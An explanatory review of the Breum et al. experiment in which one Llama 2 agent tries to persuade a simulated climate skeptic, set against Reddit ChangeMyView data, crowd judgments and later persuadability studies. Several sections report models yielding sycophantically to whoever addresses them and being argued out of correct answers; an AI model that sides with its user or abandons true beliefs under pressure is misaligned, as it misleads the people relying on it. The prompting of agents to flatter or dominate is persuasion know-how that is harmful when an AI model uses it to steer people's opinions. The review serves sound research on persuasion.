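# The Breum et al. experiment on persuasion between language models about climate change

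## The question and the nine kinds of social intent

Breum, Egdal and colleagues (2023), in *The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, studied how well large language models persuade one another, and whether the arguments that work on a model also convince people. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text that writes replies to the text it receives. The five researchers, all at the IT University of Copenhagen, used two copies of Llama-2-70B-chat. One, the Convincer, argued that climate change is real. The other, the Skeptic, played someone who doubts it and ended each conversation with a yes or a no. Human judges then compared the Convincer's arguments in pairs. The abstract of the version published in May 2024 at a conference on web and social media says that arguments using factual knowledge, trust, support and status worked best on both audiences.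 This is accurate, but the order differed between the two. The human judges ranked knowledge far ahead of everything else, while the Skeptic yielded most often to trust and support, with knowledge only fourth.

### Why simulate a skeptic

Breum and colleagues asked whether LLMs can reproduce realistic patterns of persuasion and opinion change, whether a prompt can make them argue in distinct persuasive styles, and whether people also consider the arguments that persuade LLM agents effective.

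Breum and colleagues ran the experiment partly because they worried that easily produced machine-written arguments might steer public opinion in online debates, and partly because data was scarce. Researchers who study how opinions spread depend on records of what people do online, and social media platforms have been restricting access to those records as concern over personal data has grown. Simulated people would avoid both the restrictions and the privacy concerns. A researcher can also run the same conversation a hundred times, change one instruction and run it again, which is impossible with a real climate skeptic. All of this depends on people and models responding to the same arguments. But Breum and colleagues knew that in earlier simulations, networks of LLM agents had drifted toward factually correct opinions in a way that real social networks do not, probably because of safeguards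 built into the models.

The researchers gave each agent its role in a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. They told the Skeptic that it was a climate change skeptic and that a believer would try to change its mind. They told the Convincer that it had one chance to convince such a skeptic. They either left the Convincer's prompt at that, which produced what they call a baseline argument, or added a few sentences prescribing a persuasion strategy.

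### What Habermas contributes

The strategies go back to a theory of what people do when they speak. Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), a German philosopher and social theorist, held that the meaning of an utterance lies partly in the act the speaker performs with it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)* gives the example of saying that it is snowy in Chicago, which can be a warning to drive carefully, a plea to put off a trip, or the answer to a question. Philosophers call the act performed the illocutionary force of the utterance. Habermas also held that a speaker vouches that the content is true, that saying it is right in the circumstances, and that they mean it. The listener may challenge any of these claims and ask for reasons.

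Habermas uses the term "communicative action" for talk in which both sides aim at mutual understanding, which he says rests on "shared knowledge, mutual trust, and accord with one another". Breum and colleagues take from this the idea that a speaker can strengthen an argument by conveying the right intent.

Breum et al. borrow rather loosely from Habermas. In the translator's introduction to Habermas (2001), a volume of early lectures and essays, communicative speakers seek understanding while strategic speakers pursue their own ends, and in an ideal discussion only the "unforced force of the better argument" counts. By this distinction, a Convincer instructed to win while being admiring is a strategic speaker. The theory gives a reason to expect knowledge, trust and common ground to persuade, but no reason to expect flattery to do so.

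### The nine dimensions and their prompts

Three broad terms are too few for an experiment. *Coloring in the Links* (Deri, Rappaz and colleagues, 2018) had a more detailed list, though it was made to classify human relationships rather than arguments. Deri and colleagues narrowed the literature in sociology and social psychology to 19 influential articles and found eight recurring dimensions. They then asked 100 online workers for words that describe their own relationships, had another 100 rate the resulting 220 words, and grouped words with similar ratings. The groups added fun and conflict, which the articles had not treated as dimensions. Knowledge, similarity and identity did not appear in the workers' words, and Deri and colleagues suggest this may be because they are the hardest to verbalize.

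Breum and colleagues left out romance, one of the ten kinds of social intent, and wrote a Convincer prompt for each of the other nine. The example sentences below are illustrations, not lines from the study.

| Dimension | Meaning | Example | Gist of the Convincer's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Exchanging ideas or facts | "These measurements show the glaciers shrinking." | Be logical and factual; share information; teach the listener about the dangers of climate change |
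| Trust | Relying on another's actions or judgment | "I trust you to weigh this fairly." | Build mutual trust; stress honesty, reliability and loyalty; express willingness to rely on the listener's judgment |
| Status | Giving someone respect, gratitude or admiration | "You have clearly thought hard about this." | Confer status on the listener; be admiring, appreciative and respectful |
| Support | Giving emotional or practical aid | "This is a lot to take in, and you are not alone." | Be friendly and caring; offer sympathy, encouragement and companionship |
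| Similarity | Pointing to shared interests, motives or outlooks | "We both want clean air for our children." | Highlight only common ground; emphasize how alike the two are |
| Identity | Pointing to membership of the same group | "We farmers look after this land together." | Argue in terms of community, unity and shared belonging |
| Power | Exerting control over another's behavior or outcomes | "The matter is settled, and you will have to accept it." | Assert authority; show unwavering confidence; convey command and dominance |
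| Fun | Sharing laughter and enjoyment | "Even the penguins are pricing sunscreen." | Be witty, playful and cheerful |
| Conflict | Expressing opposed views | "You are wrong, and it makes me furious." | Argue as if angry; disagree heavily; be negative |

The labels "status" and "power" are easy to misread. Status here means esteem that the speaker shows the listener, not the speaker's own credentials. Deri and colleagues called this dimension respect and illustrated it with a law clerk's attitude to a judge, so a Convincer with the status prompt is flattering the Skeptic. A speaker who invokes their own rank is using power.

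The trust prompt contains instructions for the Convincer to be honest and reliable, and to emphasize that it will rely on the Skeptic's judgment. The second instruction follows from the definition in Deri and colleagues, where trusting someone means letting one's fortunes depend on them, as when a player in an economics experiment hands over money and lets another player decide how to divide the proceeds. Telling the Skeptic that its judgment will be relied on is also a compliment, so trust overlaps with status in practice, and the success of one may be partly due to the other.

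The prompts also differ in ways that have little to do with the theory. The power prompt includes a list of keywords that people use to describe relationships of power, and one of them, "pretentious", is poor advice for a persuader. The similarity prompt restricts the Convincer to common ground, which leaves little room for evidence. Only the knowledge prompt names the dangers of climate change as something to teach. The ranking of the nine dimensions is therefore also a ranking of nine particular wordings, and a different wording of the same dimension might have ranked higher or lower.

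### What worked on people on Reddit

Human evidence on these dimensions already existed. In *The language of opinion change on social media under the lens of communicative action*, Monti, Aiello and colleagues (2022) analyzed ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. The researchers kept 46,046 posts on political and social issues, with about 3.7 million comments, of which 38,165 (roughly 1%) earned a delta.

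There were too many comments, 3.7 million, to read for social intent, so the researchers used a classifier that Choi, Aiello and colleagues described in *Ten Social Dimensions of Conversations and Relationships* (2020). Crowd workers had labeled about 9,000 sentences, nine-tenths of them from Reddit. Three workers read each sentence, and it counted as an example of a dimension if at least two of them chose it. For 41 percent of the sentences, no two workers chose the same dimension. Choi and colleagues then trained a separate model for each dimension to give new sentences a score between 0 and 1.

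The usual measure of such a model is its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random sentence that conveys the dimension than to a random sentence that does not. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The average here was 0.84, but scores varied by dimension: 0.94 for fun, 0.82 for knowledge, 0.77 for trust and 0.75 for identity. Trust, which is central to Habermas's account, is one of the dimensions the classifier detects least well.

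Monti and colleagues gave each comment the score of its highest-scoring sentence, and counted roughly the top 15 percent on each dimension as conveying it. They then compared comments with and without a delta by means of odds ratios. The odds of something are the cases where it holds divided by the cases where it does not, and an odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, so that 1 means no difference. Here is knowledge, worked with round numbers close to theirs:

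- Suppose 15 of every 100 comments without a delta convey knowledge. The odds are 15/85, or about 0.176.
- Suppose 28 of every 100 comments with a delta convey it. The odds are 28/72, or about 0.389.
- The odds ratio is 0.389/0.176, or about 2.2.

Monti and colleagues report an odds ratio of 2.19, or +119 percent. Their calculation also gives long comments less weight, since a comment with more sentences has more chances to score high on something. Applying the round numbers above to the forum's totals implies that only about 1.9 percent of comments conveying knowledge earned a delta, about twice the 0.9 percent rate for other comments.

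Similarity came next at +80 percent and trust at +65 percent. These results closely match the accord, knowledge and trust that Habermas had named, and Monti and colleagues read them as support for the theory. Power, support and identity also appeared more often in comments that earned a delta. Comments in which the classifier found no social intent had an odds ratio of 0.23, so their odds of changing a mind were less than a quarter of those of other comments. Some of that gap may come from length, because a one-line comment has little room for either social intent or an argument.

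Status was the exception, as comments conveying it were less likely to earn a delta (odds ratio 0.93 in a regression that controlled for the other dimensions and for how positive or negative the comment sounded). Monti and colleagues suggest that people who praise a poster usually agree with the poster, and so are not trying to change the poster's mind. If that is right, we can infer little from the Reddit result about what happens when a persuader combines praise with disagreement, as the Convincer does under the status prompt.

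A similar problem affects trust. The classifier ignores direction, so "I trust you" and "you trust me" count equally. Several winning comments that Monti and colleagues quote for trust express belief in third parties, such as the people whose account is under discussion, whereas the Convincer's prompt specifies trust between speaker and listener. Because the two studies use the same label for different behavior, a match or mismatch between their results on trust is hard to interpret.

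### How far the Reddit evidence goes

The data are observational. Monti and colleagues argue that one source of bias is absent because posters do not choose who replies to them. But people who bring facts to an argument may also be better at arguing, and the statistics cannot separate the effect of the facts from the effect of skill. The pattern stayed much the same when the researchers looked only at comments that the poster had answered, which counts against the simpler objection that most losing comments fail because the poster never reads them.

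People who post on ChangeMyView are also unusual because they have asked for counterarguments, and the forum's rules call for an effort to understand other views. Monti and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it brings the forum close to Habermas's ideal of discussion, but they acknowledge that participants probably select themselves for openness. A committed climate skeptic who hasn't asked for counterarguments may respond quite differently.

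The human evidence is also not fully independent of the experiment it motivated. Luca Maria Aiello co-authored the list of dimensions, the classifier, the Reddit study and the LLM experiment. Breum and colleagues also used the same classifier to check whether the Convincer's arguments conveyed the intent its prompt called for, and found that the arguments did so for every dimension except power. Any blind spot in the classifier therefore affects both studies.

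Finally, social intent explains very little about which comments earn deltas on the forum. Monti and colleagues report an adjusted pseudo-R², which measures how much a statistical model improves on knowing only the overall rate of deltas, with 0 meaning no improvement. Their fullest model, which included the social dimensions, sentiment and the political groups that the two users shared, reached 0.023, compared with 0.009 without the social dimensions. Whether a comment earns a delta therefore depends mostly on factors the model leaves out, which Monti and colleagues say likely include the topic, the commenter's reputation and the quality of the argument.

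## What persuaded the simulated skeptic

Every conversation followed the same five-step script, and Breum and colleagues wrote two of the steps in advance. The Skeptic opened with the fixed line "Climate change is a hoax". The Convincer wrote one argument, and the Skeptic wrote a reply. The Convincer then asked a fixed question, "are you convinced that climate change is real and caused by human actions?" The Skeptic had to begin its answer with yes or no and then explain why. Llama 2 keeps no memory between messages, so the program copied the whole conversation into each new prompt. The prompt for the Skeptic's verdict therefore included its own earlier reply.

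The Convincer had to show that climate change is real, but the closing question also covered whether humans cause it. A Skeptic that accepted the warming but attributed it to the sun would therefore have had to answer no.

The researchers set the Skeptic's stubbornness in its system prompt. The moderate Skeptic's prompt simply calls it a climate change skeptic. The soft version says "You are not entirely sure climate change is real", and the hard version says "You are very skeptical towards climate change. You are difficult to convince". All three opened with the hoax line, which doesn't fit the soft Skeptic's uncertainty. Each of ten Convincers (the baseline and one for each social dimension) had 100 dialogues with each of the three Skeptics, for a total of 3,000. The probability of persuasion is the share of the 100 dialogues in each condition that ended in a yes.

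All dimensions but power passed the classifier check on the Convincer's arguments, but the check was modest. Breum and colleagues adjusted the scores for length and used a t-test to see whether each dimension's average differed from the baseline average by more than chance would explain. For trust, passing means only that the trust arguments conveyed more trust than the baseline arguments did, and they may have conveyed more support and status as well. Breum and colleagues suggest that power may have failed because of the classifier, which had seen few examples of power in training.

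### The Skeptic's ranking

Averaged over the dimensions, the probability of persuasion fell as the Skeptic became more stubborn, by 48 percent from soft to moderate and by a further 73 percent from moderate to hard. This implies that the hard Skeptic answered yes about a seventh as often as the soft one (0.52 × 0.27 ≈ 0.14). Breum and colleagues take the decline as a sign that LLM agents reproduce human patterns of persuasion. But a model told in its prompt that it is difficult to convince would yield less just by following that instruction, whether or not it handled arguments the way people do.

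The ranking of the dimensions is more informative, because no prompt told the Skeptic which kind of argument to prefer. Against the moderate Skeptic, only trust and support succeeded in more than half of the dialogues. Status came third, at about 40%, and knowledge fourth. Power did about as well as the baseline, and identity and conflict did worse. The order stayed much the same at the other levels of stubbornness, except that knowledge and similarity lost most of their persuasive effect against the hard Skeptic. On Reddit, by contrast, knowledge had the strongest association with changed minds, and status had a slightly negative one.

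Chance could account for some of this order. If the true probability is p, the standard error of a share based on 100 dialogues is √(p(1−p)/100). For p = 0.5 this is 0.05, which gives a 95 percent margin of 1.96 × 0.05, or about ±0.10. The difference between two conditions includes the sampling error of both, so when both shares are near 0.5, they must differ by about 0.14 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

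By that standard, trust and support clearly beat status only if they reached about 0.54, and "over half" could mean less than that. The order of trust and support is doubtful for the same reason, and so is the order of status and knowledge if they were close. Ten conditions also make 45 possible comparisons, so we would expect about two to pass the test by chance even if all ten were equally persuasive. The data can distinguish a strategy that works half the time from one that works a fifth of the time, but they can't reliably rank strategies with similar success rates.

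### Why a yes may not mean persuasion

A yes is evidence of persuasion only if the Skeptic would otherwise have said no. Breum and colleagues report no run without an argument, so we don't know how often the Skeptic would have given way to the closing question alone. The baseline doesn't show this, because a baseline argument is still a full argument for climate change. They also report no run in which a Convincer argued for denial. This omission is more serious because, in their script, the argument favors a yes, the model's training probably does too, and so would a habit of agreeing with whoever is speaking.

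Other simulations clearly show the effect of training. In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (2023), Chuang, Goyal and colleagues gave ten GPT-3.5 agents different personas and had them exchange tweets on 15 topics with known answers. A classifier rated their opinions from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). In one run, all ten agents began by strongly agreeing that global warming is a conspiracy, but their average rating ended at −1.3. Agents that gave their opinion ten times without talking to others also tended to move toward the accepted answer.

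The drift depended on how the claim was worded, though. When the claim was that global warming is real and all ten agents began by rejecting it, they moved only from −2 to −1.2. That wording is closer to the question the Skeptic had to answer, so the drift may have been weaker in the Llama experiment. Chuang and colleagues also slowed the drift by instructing agents to dismiss any information that contradicted their beliefs, much as the hard Skeptic's prompt made it say yes less often.

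A later experiment also included arguments for the other side. In *To Manipulate or Not*, Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil (2026) ran 480 debates of 20 rounds each between agents built on GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. One agent argued that climate change has mainly human causes, argued that it has mainly natural causes, or took a neutral position. The other had no assigned position. Both rated their opinion from 0 (natural causes) to 6 (human causes). The unassigned agents went from 5.28 to 5.02 on average when they faced arguments for human causes, and from 5.33 to 4.81 when they faced arguments for natural ones. The average change differed by only about a quarter of a point between the two conditions, partly because agents that started near 6 had little room to rise. But the agents assigned to argue for natural causes also moved toward the opposing view, from 2.59 to 3.89.

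Models can also be persuaded away from the truth. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tried to talk six models out of correct answers to yes-or-no questions. Within four turns of persuasion, GPT-4o-mini switched from right to wrong on 16 percent of the general factual questions, Llama 3.3-70B on 55 percent and the small Llama 3.2-3B on 96 percent. If Llama 2 resembles its successors, the Skeptic may have been easy to persuade in either direction, and a Convincer arguing for denial might have persuaded a believer.

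The content of an argument may hardly matter to a simulated listener. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, compared GPT-5 as a persuader with a program that only repeated, at every turn, that the proposition was true, or that it was false. An ordinary LLM playing the listener moved 0.076 further, on a scale from 0 to 1, under repetition than under GPT-5's arguments. In one case, where the claim was that governments should have the right to censor the internet, the simulated listener's agreement ended at 0.03 after GPT-5's arguments and at 0.92 after repetition.

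Moore and colleagues then ranked six persuaders. Repetition came second when the ordinary LLM played the listener, but last when the listener was a simulation that updated its beliefs by explicit rules of probability. So a ranking of persuaders can depend heavily on the listener. The ordinary LLM did better on another test, though only on one topic. It predicted people's beliefs after a debate about as well as the responses of other people with similar starting beliefs did.

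### Agreement with whoever is speaking

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with its user. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) observed something like it in debates between people and GPT-4o. They recruited 266 participants and used 50 controversial topics, none purely factual, so a drift toward accepted fact can't explain much of the result. In the two chatbot groups, the model began on the opposite side from the participant. It moved by 1.19 points on a five-point scale, or 1.48 when it had personal information about the participant. The participants in these groups moved by 0.87 and 0.93 points, hardly more than the 0.75 in a control group that only read a statement.

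Agreement with the speaker and loyalty to a default opinion are hard to tell apart when both lead to yes. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, by Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), offers a way to do it. Their equation treats each shift in an agent's opinion as a sum of pulls. Leaving out the advantage of speaking first and the fading of each effect over time, it reads:

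shift = a × (partner's opinion − own opinion) + b × (model's default − own opinion) + c × (full agreement − own opinion)

Here a measures the influence of the conversation, b the influence of the model's default view, and c the tendency to agree with any statement. The researchers put every statement in a positive and a negated form, for example that climate change is or is not an important issue. Negating a statement reverses the effect of the default view but doesn't change the tendency to agree, which lets the researchers estimate b and c separately. In most of the six models they tested, the default view had the largest effect and the conversation the second largest. The tendency to agree was usually smaller, though it varied a lot between models.

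That tendency differs slightly from siding with a particular speaker. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) isolates this second tendency by giving a model users who agree, disagree or stay neutral. A verdict that changes with the user is sycophantic, while one that stays the same reflects the model's own leaning. The Skeptic faced one question, in one wording, from a speaker who always wanted a yes, so it is impossible to tell from its answers which tendency influenced them.

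Cau and Pansanella (2025) argue in *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* that LLM agents do not simply give in. In their simulated debates, agents accepted some opinions more readily than others, depending on how the discussion was framed. But logical fallacies, particularly those of relevance and credibility, also helped change the agents' opinions, so this selectivity does not make them good judges of arguments.

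Breum and colleagues partly answer these doubts by reporting that the Skeptic's explanation matched its yes or no in every conversation. But the Skeptic wrote the explanation after giving its answer, and language models usually continue a text consistently, so the match is weak evidence of why it chose yes. The researchers concede that the mechanism is unknown. They write that if agents lack a humanlike understanding of arguments, it is questionable whether the quality of an argument causes a change of opinion.

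### What could still explain the differences

None of these objections invalidates the ranking. All ten Convincers faced the same Skeptic, with the same training and closing question. A constant bias toward answering yes would raise every score, but it would not by itself rank trust and support above knowledge, so something in the arguments affected this model's answers. For instance, a friendly message may have led the Skeptic to reply in a friendly way, which then made yes a more likely answer, though Breum and colleagues did not test this.

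Breum et al. found that the most persuasive dimensions tended to produce longer arguments. Within each dimension, successful arguments were also slightly longer on average than failed ones, especially against the hard Skeptic. They present length as an example of a simple confounder, a hidden factor that could account for a result, and leave separating out its effect to others. Giving every Convincer the same word limit would have been an easy first step.

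Breum et al. also acknowledge that one exchange on one topic is a narrow basis, and that they arrived at their prompts by trial and error. Using a single model is at least as great a limitation. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) challenges the common premise that the prompt controls an agent and the underlying LLM is interchangeable. In the paper's debates about the causes of climate change, Siahkamari and colleagues found that two Luna agents drew closer together, while a Luna agent and a Gemini agent moved further apart on average.

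### Comparing models with people who changed their minds

The most direct way to test LLMs as stand-ins for people is to check whether the same arguments persuade both. Chen, Chen and Li (2026) did this in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, using 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. Eight LLMs played the role of the original poster, read each reply separately, and decided whether it had changed their view.

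Chen and colleagues measured each model's agreement with the real posters using Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement, so perfect agreement gives 1 and guessing gives 0. Half of the replies had earned a delta, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The best model, GPT-5.5, was right 58.9 percent of the time, so its κ was (0.589 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.178. The worst, GPT-4o-mini, was right about 54 percent of the time, with a κ of 0.079.

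These scores are poor, but the labels are hard to predict. Each one records how one particular person reacted to one reply, and the models had no information about that person beyond the post. Another human reader might not have done much better, but Chen and colleagues don't report human performance. Some replies without a delta may also have helped to persuade the poster later in the discussion. Still, the models agreed with one another (κ from 0.190 to 0.548) more than with the posters, so they seem to share ways of judging that people do not.

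The models differed widely in how readily they yielded. Judging by the error rates Chen and colleagues report, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite accepted about 80 percent of the replies when playing the poster, and GLM-4.7 about 32 percent. When Gemini predicted the poster's reaction as an outside observer, it accepted only about 20 percent of the same replies. All eight models were more resistant as observers. Chen and colleagues connect this with sycophancy, because a model playing the poster receives the argument as a message addressed to it. The Skeptic in the Breum et al. experiment was also in this position, where models yield more readily.

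Longer replies and replies with links were more persuasive to both people and models, which suggests that the length of the Convincer's arguments may have mattered for reasons that also apply to people. Replies that used words that were not in the post were more persuasive to people but less persuasive to models. Words such as "we" and "our" made no reliable difference to people but made models less likely to be persuaded, which fits the Skeptic's poor response to appeals to identity.

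The results for emotion look harder to reconcile with the Skeptic's preference for support. Chen and colleagues had another LLM label each reply for logos (reasons and evidence), pathos (emotion) and ethos (the credibility of a speaker or source). Replies that relied on pathos alone persuaded people 41.67 percent of the time and the models 24.34 percent of the time. But only about 60 of the 6,032 replies (1.0 percent) were of this kind, so the human figure has a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

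The categories also differ, since pathos includes fear and moral outrage, whereas the support prompt covers sympathy, encouragement and companionship. A supportive Convincer still had to make a case for climate change, so many of its arguments would probably count as both logos and pathos. In the Reddit data, combinations generally did better than single appeals for both people and models. The apparent conflict is therefore weak evidence against the Skeptic's ranking.

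The debates with GPT-4o also don't show that the model is especially susceptible to emotion. Jiang and colleagues say in a figure caption that emotion and personal stories are the appeals most likely to shift the model. But the rates in their text are 40 percent for each of these and 41 percent for logical appeals, a difference too small to be worth explaining.

Credibility is a closer comparison, because the trust prompt begins with the instruction to "make use of ethos". Replies that combined all three appeals persuaded the eight models 65.93 percent of the time and people 57.08 percent, and Chen and colleagues conclude that models give credibility too much weight. Some of that gap may come from models that accept most replies. But Moore and colleagues found that more ethos was associated with less belief change among 32 people who debated GPT-5, and in 750 debates from an earlier study.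 These are correlations, and the trust prompt covers more than ethos, but they give a reason to suspect that trust, one of the two strategies that worked best on the Skeptic, worked partly because of a preference that people do not share.

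## Which arguments human judges found convincing

To find out whether people were persuaded by the same arguments as the Skeptic, Breum and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw two of the Convincer's arguments side by side, in random order, and chose the more convincing one. Choosing between two texts is easier than rating one text's persuasiveness, and enough choices can be combined into a ranking.

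Each pair contained arguments from two different dimensions, with the baseline counted as a dimension. The researchers left out power because its arguments had not differed significantly from the baseline on the classifier check. The other eight dimensions and the baseline make 36 combinations. With five pairs per combination and ten judges per pair, there were 1,800 judgments.

Paid crowd work attracts careless and automated answers, so the researchers admitted only workers with a long record of accepted tasks and displayed the arguments as images, which are harder to feed to a program. They also added 10 percent more pairs as controls, each setting a baseline argument against one that looked similar but made weak or invalid points. They discarded the answers of anyone who failed more than a quarter of the controls or never saw one. After excluding 16 annotators, they had 2,016 judgments,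 probably including those on control pairs.

The judges agreed with one another fairly well. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's κ for more than two judges, was 0.52. If two judges would agree half the time by chance, this means that two judges agreed 76 percent of the time (0.5 + 0.52 × 0.5). They would have agreed slightly more often, 80 percent of the time, if the ten judges had split nine to one on every pair of arguments.

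### How the choices became scores

Breum and colleagues turned the choices into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option i a positive strength score p_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

Here is how it works with three invented scores, 6 for option A, 2 for B and 1 for C:

- A beats B with probability 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75.
- A beats C with probability 6/(6 + 1), or about 0.86.
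- B beats C with probability 2/(2 + 1), or about 0.67.

Only the ratios matter, so scores of 60, 20 and 10 would give the same probabilities. In practice, the researchers start with the result of each comparison and look for the scores that make those results most probable.

A high score means that judges chose an option consistently, though they may have preferred it only slightly. If every judge found A slightly more convincing than B, A would win every time and the ratio of their scores would grow without limit.

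To ensure high-quality annotations, Breum and colleagues also limited the main ranking to pairs on which at least 80 percent of the judges agreed. But a split vote can also mean that two arguments are about equally convincing, and dropping such votes exaggerates the differences. Suppose two kinds of argument, A and B, are compared in five pairs with ten votes each, and A gets 9, 8, 6, 5 and 5 votes. Over all five pairs, A wins 33 votes to 17, a ratio of about 1.9. Only the first two pairs meet the 80 percent threshold, and in those A wins 17 to 3, a ratio of about 5.7.

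The ranking of the dimensions seems more reliable than the size of the gaps between them. The researchers tried thresholds from 50 to 90 percent, and the ranking hardly changed, except that trust rose and the baseline fell as the threshold increased. But having ten judges read the same two texts provides little evidence about other arguments of the same kind, and each combination had only five pairs.

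### Knowledge first, and a strong baseline

Human judges ranked knowledge first by a wide margin. Status, trust and support also ranked above the remaining dimensions. Support and fun did less well with the judges than with the Skeptic, and identity and conflict did poorly with both.

The baseline did better with the judges than with the Skeptic, although its prompt prescribed no strategy. Breum and colleagues think this is because baseline arguments closely resembled knowledge arguments. They used the social-dimensions classifier to turn each argument into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. They then compared the embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The average similarity between baseline and knowledge arguments was 0.95. For the other dimensions, the average similarity to baseline arguments ranged from 0.60 (conflict)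 to 0.77 (trust).

Without instructions about style, Llama 2 already made a factual case for climate change. The knowledge prompt changed that case only a little, while the other prompts made the model argue differently. The judges may therefore have preferred the knowledge arguments partly because they preferred the model's ordinary way of arguing to versions in which it had to be admiring, funny or angry.

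The exclusion of power looks odd given these figures. Power arguments had a similarity of only 0.70 to the baseline, the same as status arguments, so by this measure they were far more distinct from it than the knowledge arguments, which were kept. The omission matters a little because Chen and colleagues found that definitive words such as "certainly" made replies slightly more persuasive to real posters on ChangeMyView (odds ratio 1.07) but had no reliable effect on models. People and the Skeptic might also have responded differently to an assertive Convincer.

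### The three rankings side by side

The table compares the judges' ranking with the Skeptic's and with the Reddit results of Monti and colleagues. The Skeptic column shows results for moderate stubbornness.

| Dimension | Reddit comments | Skeptic | Human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | First (+119%) | Fourth | First, far ahead |
| Similarity | Second (+80%) | Low, but not below the baseline | Below the upper group |
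| Trust | Third (+65%) | Top two, over half persuaded | Upper group |
| Support | Positive | Top two, over half persuaded | Upper group, but weaker than with the Skeptic |
| Status | Slightly negative | Third, about 40% persuaded | Upper group |
| Power | Positive | About the same as the baseline | Left out |
| Identity | Positive | Below the baseline | Low |
| Fun | No significant association | Below knowledge, but not below the baseline | Lower than with the Skeptic |
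| Conflict | Barely positive | Below the baseline | Low |
| Baseline | No equivalent | Above only identity and conflict, level with power | Better than with the Skeptic |

Only knowledge and trust ranked near the top with the Skeptic, with the human judges and on Reddit. Support helped in all three cases, though less on Reddit, and conflict was weak in all of them. Status did well with the Skeptic and the judges but not on Reddit, while similarity did well only on Reddit. Breum and colleagues suggest that similarity did poorly with the Skeptic and the judges because the Convincer knew nothing about the Skeptic and so had little common ground to point to.

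The Skeptic's and the judges' rankings match most closely. Leaving out power and the baseline, both rankings have the same four of the eight remaining dimensions at the top. Two unrelated rankings would share a top four only once in 70 times, since there are 70 ways to choose four dimensions from eight. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because nobody decided beforehand to compare the top four.

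Argument length could also explain some of the match. In Chen and colleagues' ChangeMyView data, length was the strongest positive predictor of success with both people (odds ratio 1.46) and models (1.36). If the judges and the Skeptic both favored longer texts, their rankings could have been similar without social intent influencing them in the same way.

The difference over knowledge is harder to dismiss. Chen and colleagues sorted posts into claims of fact, value and policy and found that models agreed with people about equally poorly on all three. The mismatch between people and models, at least in general, isn't limited to factual topics. This makes it less likely that the difference arose only because climate change is a factual question and judges expected facts.

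### Convincing to a judge and persuasive to a skeptic

The judges saw only arguments that had already convinced the Skeptic. Breum and colleagues chose them this way to keep the comparison between people and models fair, and they acknowledge that the human ranking therefore excludes every argument that failed. So we can't tell from the study whether people would also have rejected the arguments the Skeptic rejected. Showing the judges a mixture of successful and failed arguments would have tested that directly.

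The selection may also have favored some dimensions over others. Fewer knowledge arguments than trust arguments had convinced the Skeptic. If the Skeptic's agreement depended even partly on an argument's quality, the remaining knowledge arguments were more strictly selected for quality, which could have added to knowledge's lead. This can't explain why identity and conflict did badly, because their arguments had passed an even stricter filter.

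The judges were also poorly suited to show what persuades skeptics. The researchers recruited them for their record of careful work, not for their views, and many probably already accepted climate change. Someone who already agrees with a conclusion may choose the argument that best supports it, but someone who rejects it might easily dismiss the same list of facts, as the hard Skeptic did.

The researchers also did not ask the judges whether their own views had changed. Because "convincing" is ambiguous, a judge who picked the knowledge argument may have meant that it persuaded them, that it would persuade someone else, or that it fit their idea of a good argument.

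Chen and colleagues found that when models became observers, acceptance fell by 23.5 to 26 percentage points for replies that used reasons and evidence and by 13.9 to 19.7 points for the rest. The order of the strategies stayed mostly the same. Nobody has made this comparison with people judging the Convincer's arguments, so it isn't clear how much the human ranking depends on the judges being onlookers.

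### When judges preferred a chatbot to a proven argument

A second crowdsourcing study makes the importance of knowledge less certain. *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2025) compared replies by LLMs with human comments that had changed someone's mind on ChangeMyView. Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B-instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo were given posts from before 2016 on social and political issues, and told only that they had one chance to change the poster's view. This prompt is almost the same as the baseline Convincer's, so the study measures how models argue when they aren't told which strategy to use.

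Dönmez and Falenska then applied the same social-dimensions classifier to the LLM replies and to 7,254 human comments from exchanges that had earned a delta. Nearly every LLM reply conveyed trust, which was the second rarest dimension in the successful human comments. The odds of conveying support were about 6.5 times as high for LLM replies as for these human comments, and the odds of conveying status were about 2.6 times as high. But the odds of conveying knowledge were 47 percent lower, and the odds of conveying similarity were 39 percent lower. Knowledge and similarity were the two dimensions that distinguished successful human comments from unsuccessful ones, both in this study and in the earlier Reddit study.

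The result for trust deserves some caution because the classifier counts phrases such as "I understand your perspective" as trust. LLM replies often opened with such phrases, which are closer to politeness than to reliance on someone's judgment.

The low score for knowledge and the factual baseline in the climate experiment come from different comparisons, so they don't necessarily conflict. The baseline arguments resembled the same model's knowledge arguments more than its attempts at humor or sympathy, but they could still have contained less knowledge than a successful Reddit comment. The topics and models also differed, and climate change lends itself to facts more than many social questions do.

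Dönmez and Falenska paired each of 100 posts with a successful human comment from Reddit and a reply by GPT-3.5-turbo. Three crowdworkers per post judged which message was more likely to change the poster's view, and the majority chose the GPT reply in 83 cases. The crowdworkers agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another chance-corrected measure) of 0.79. If knowledge drives human preferences, they should have favored the Reddit comments.

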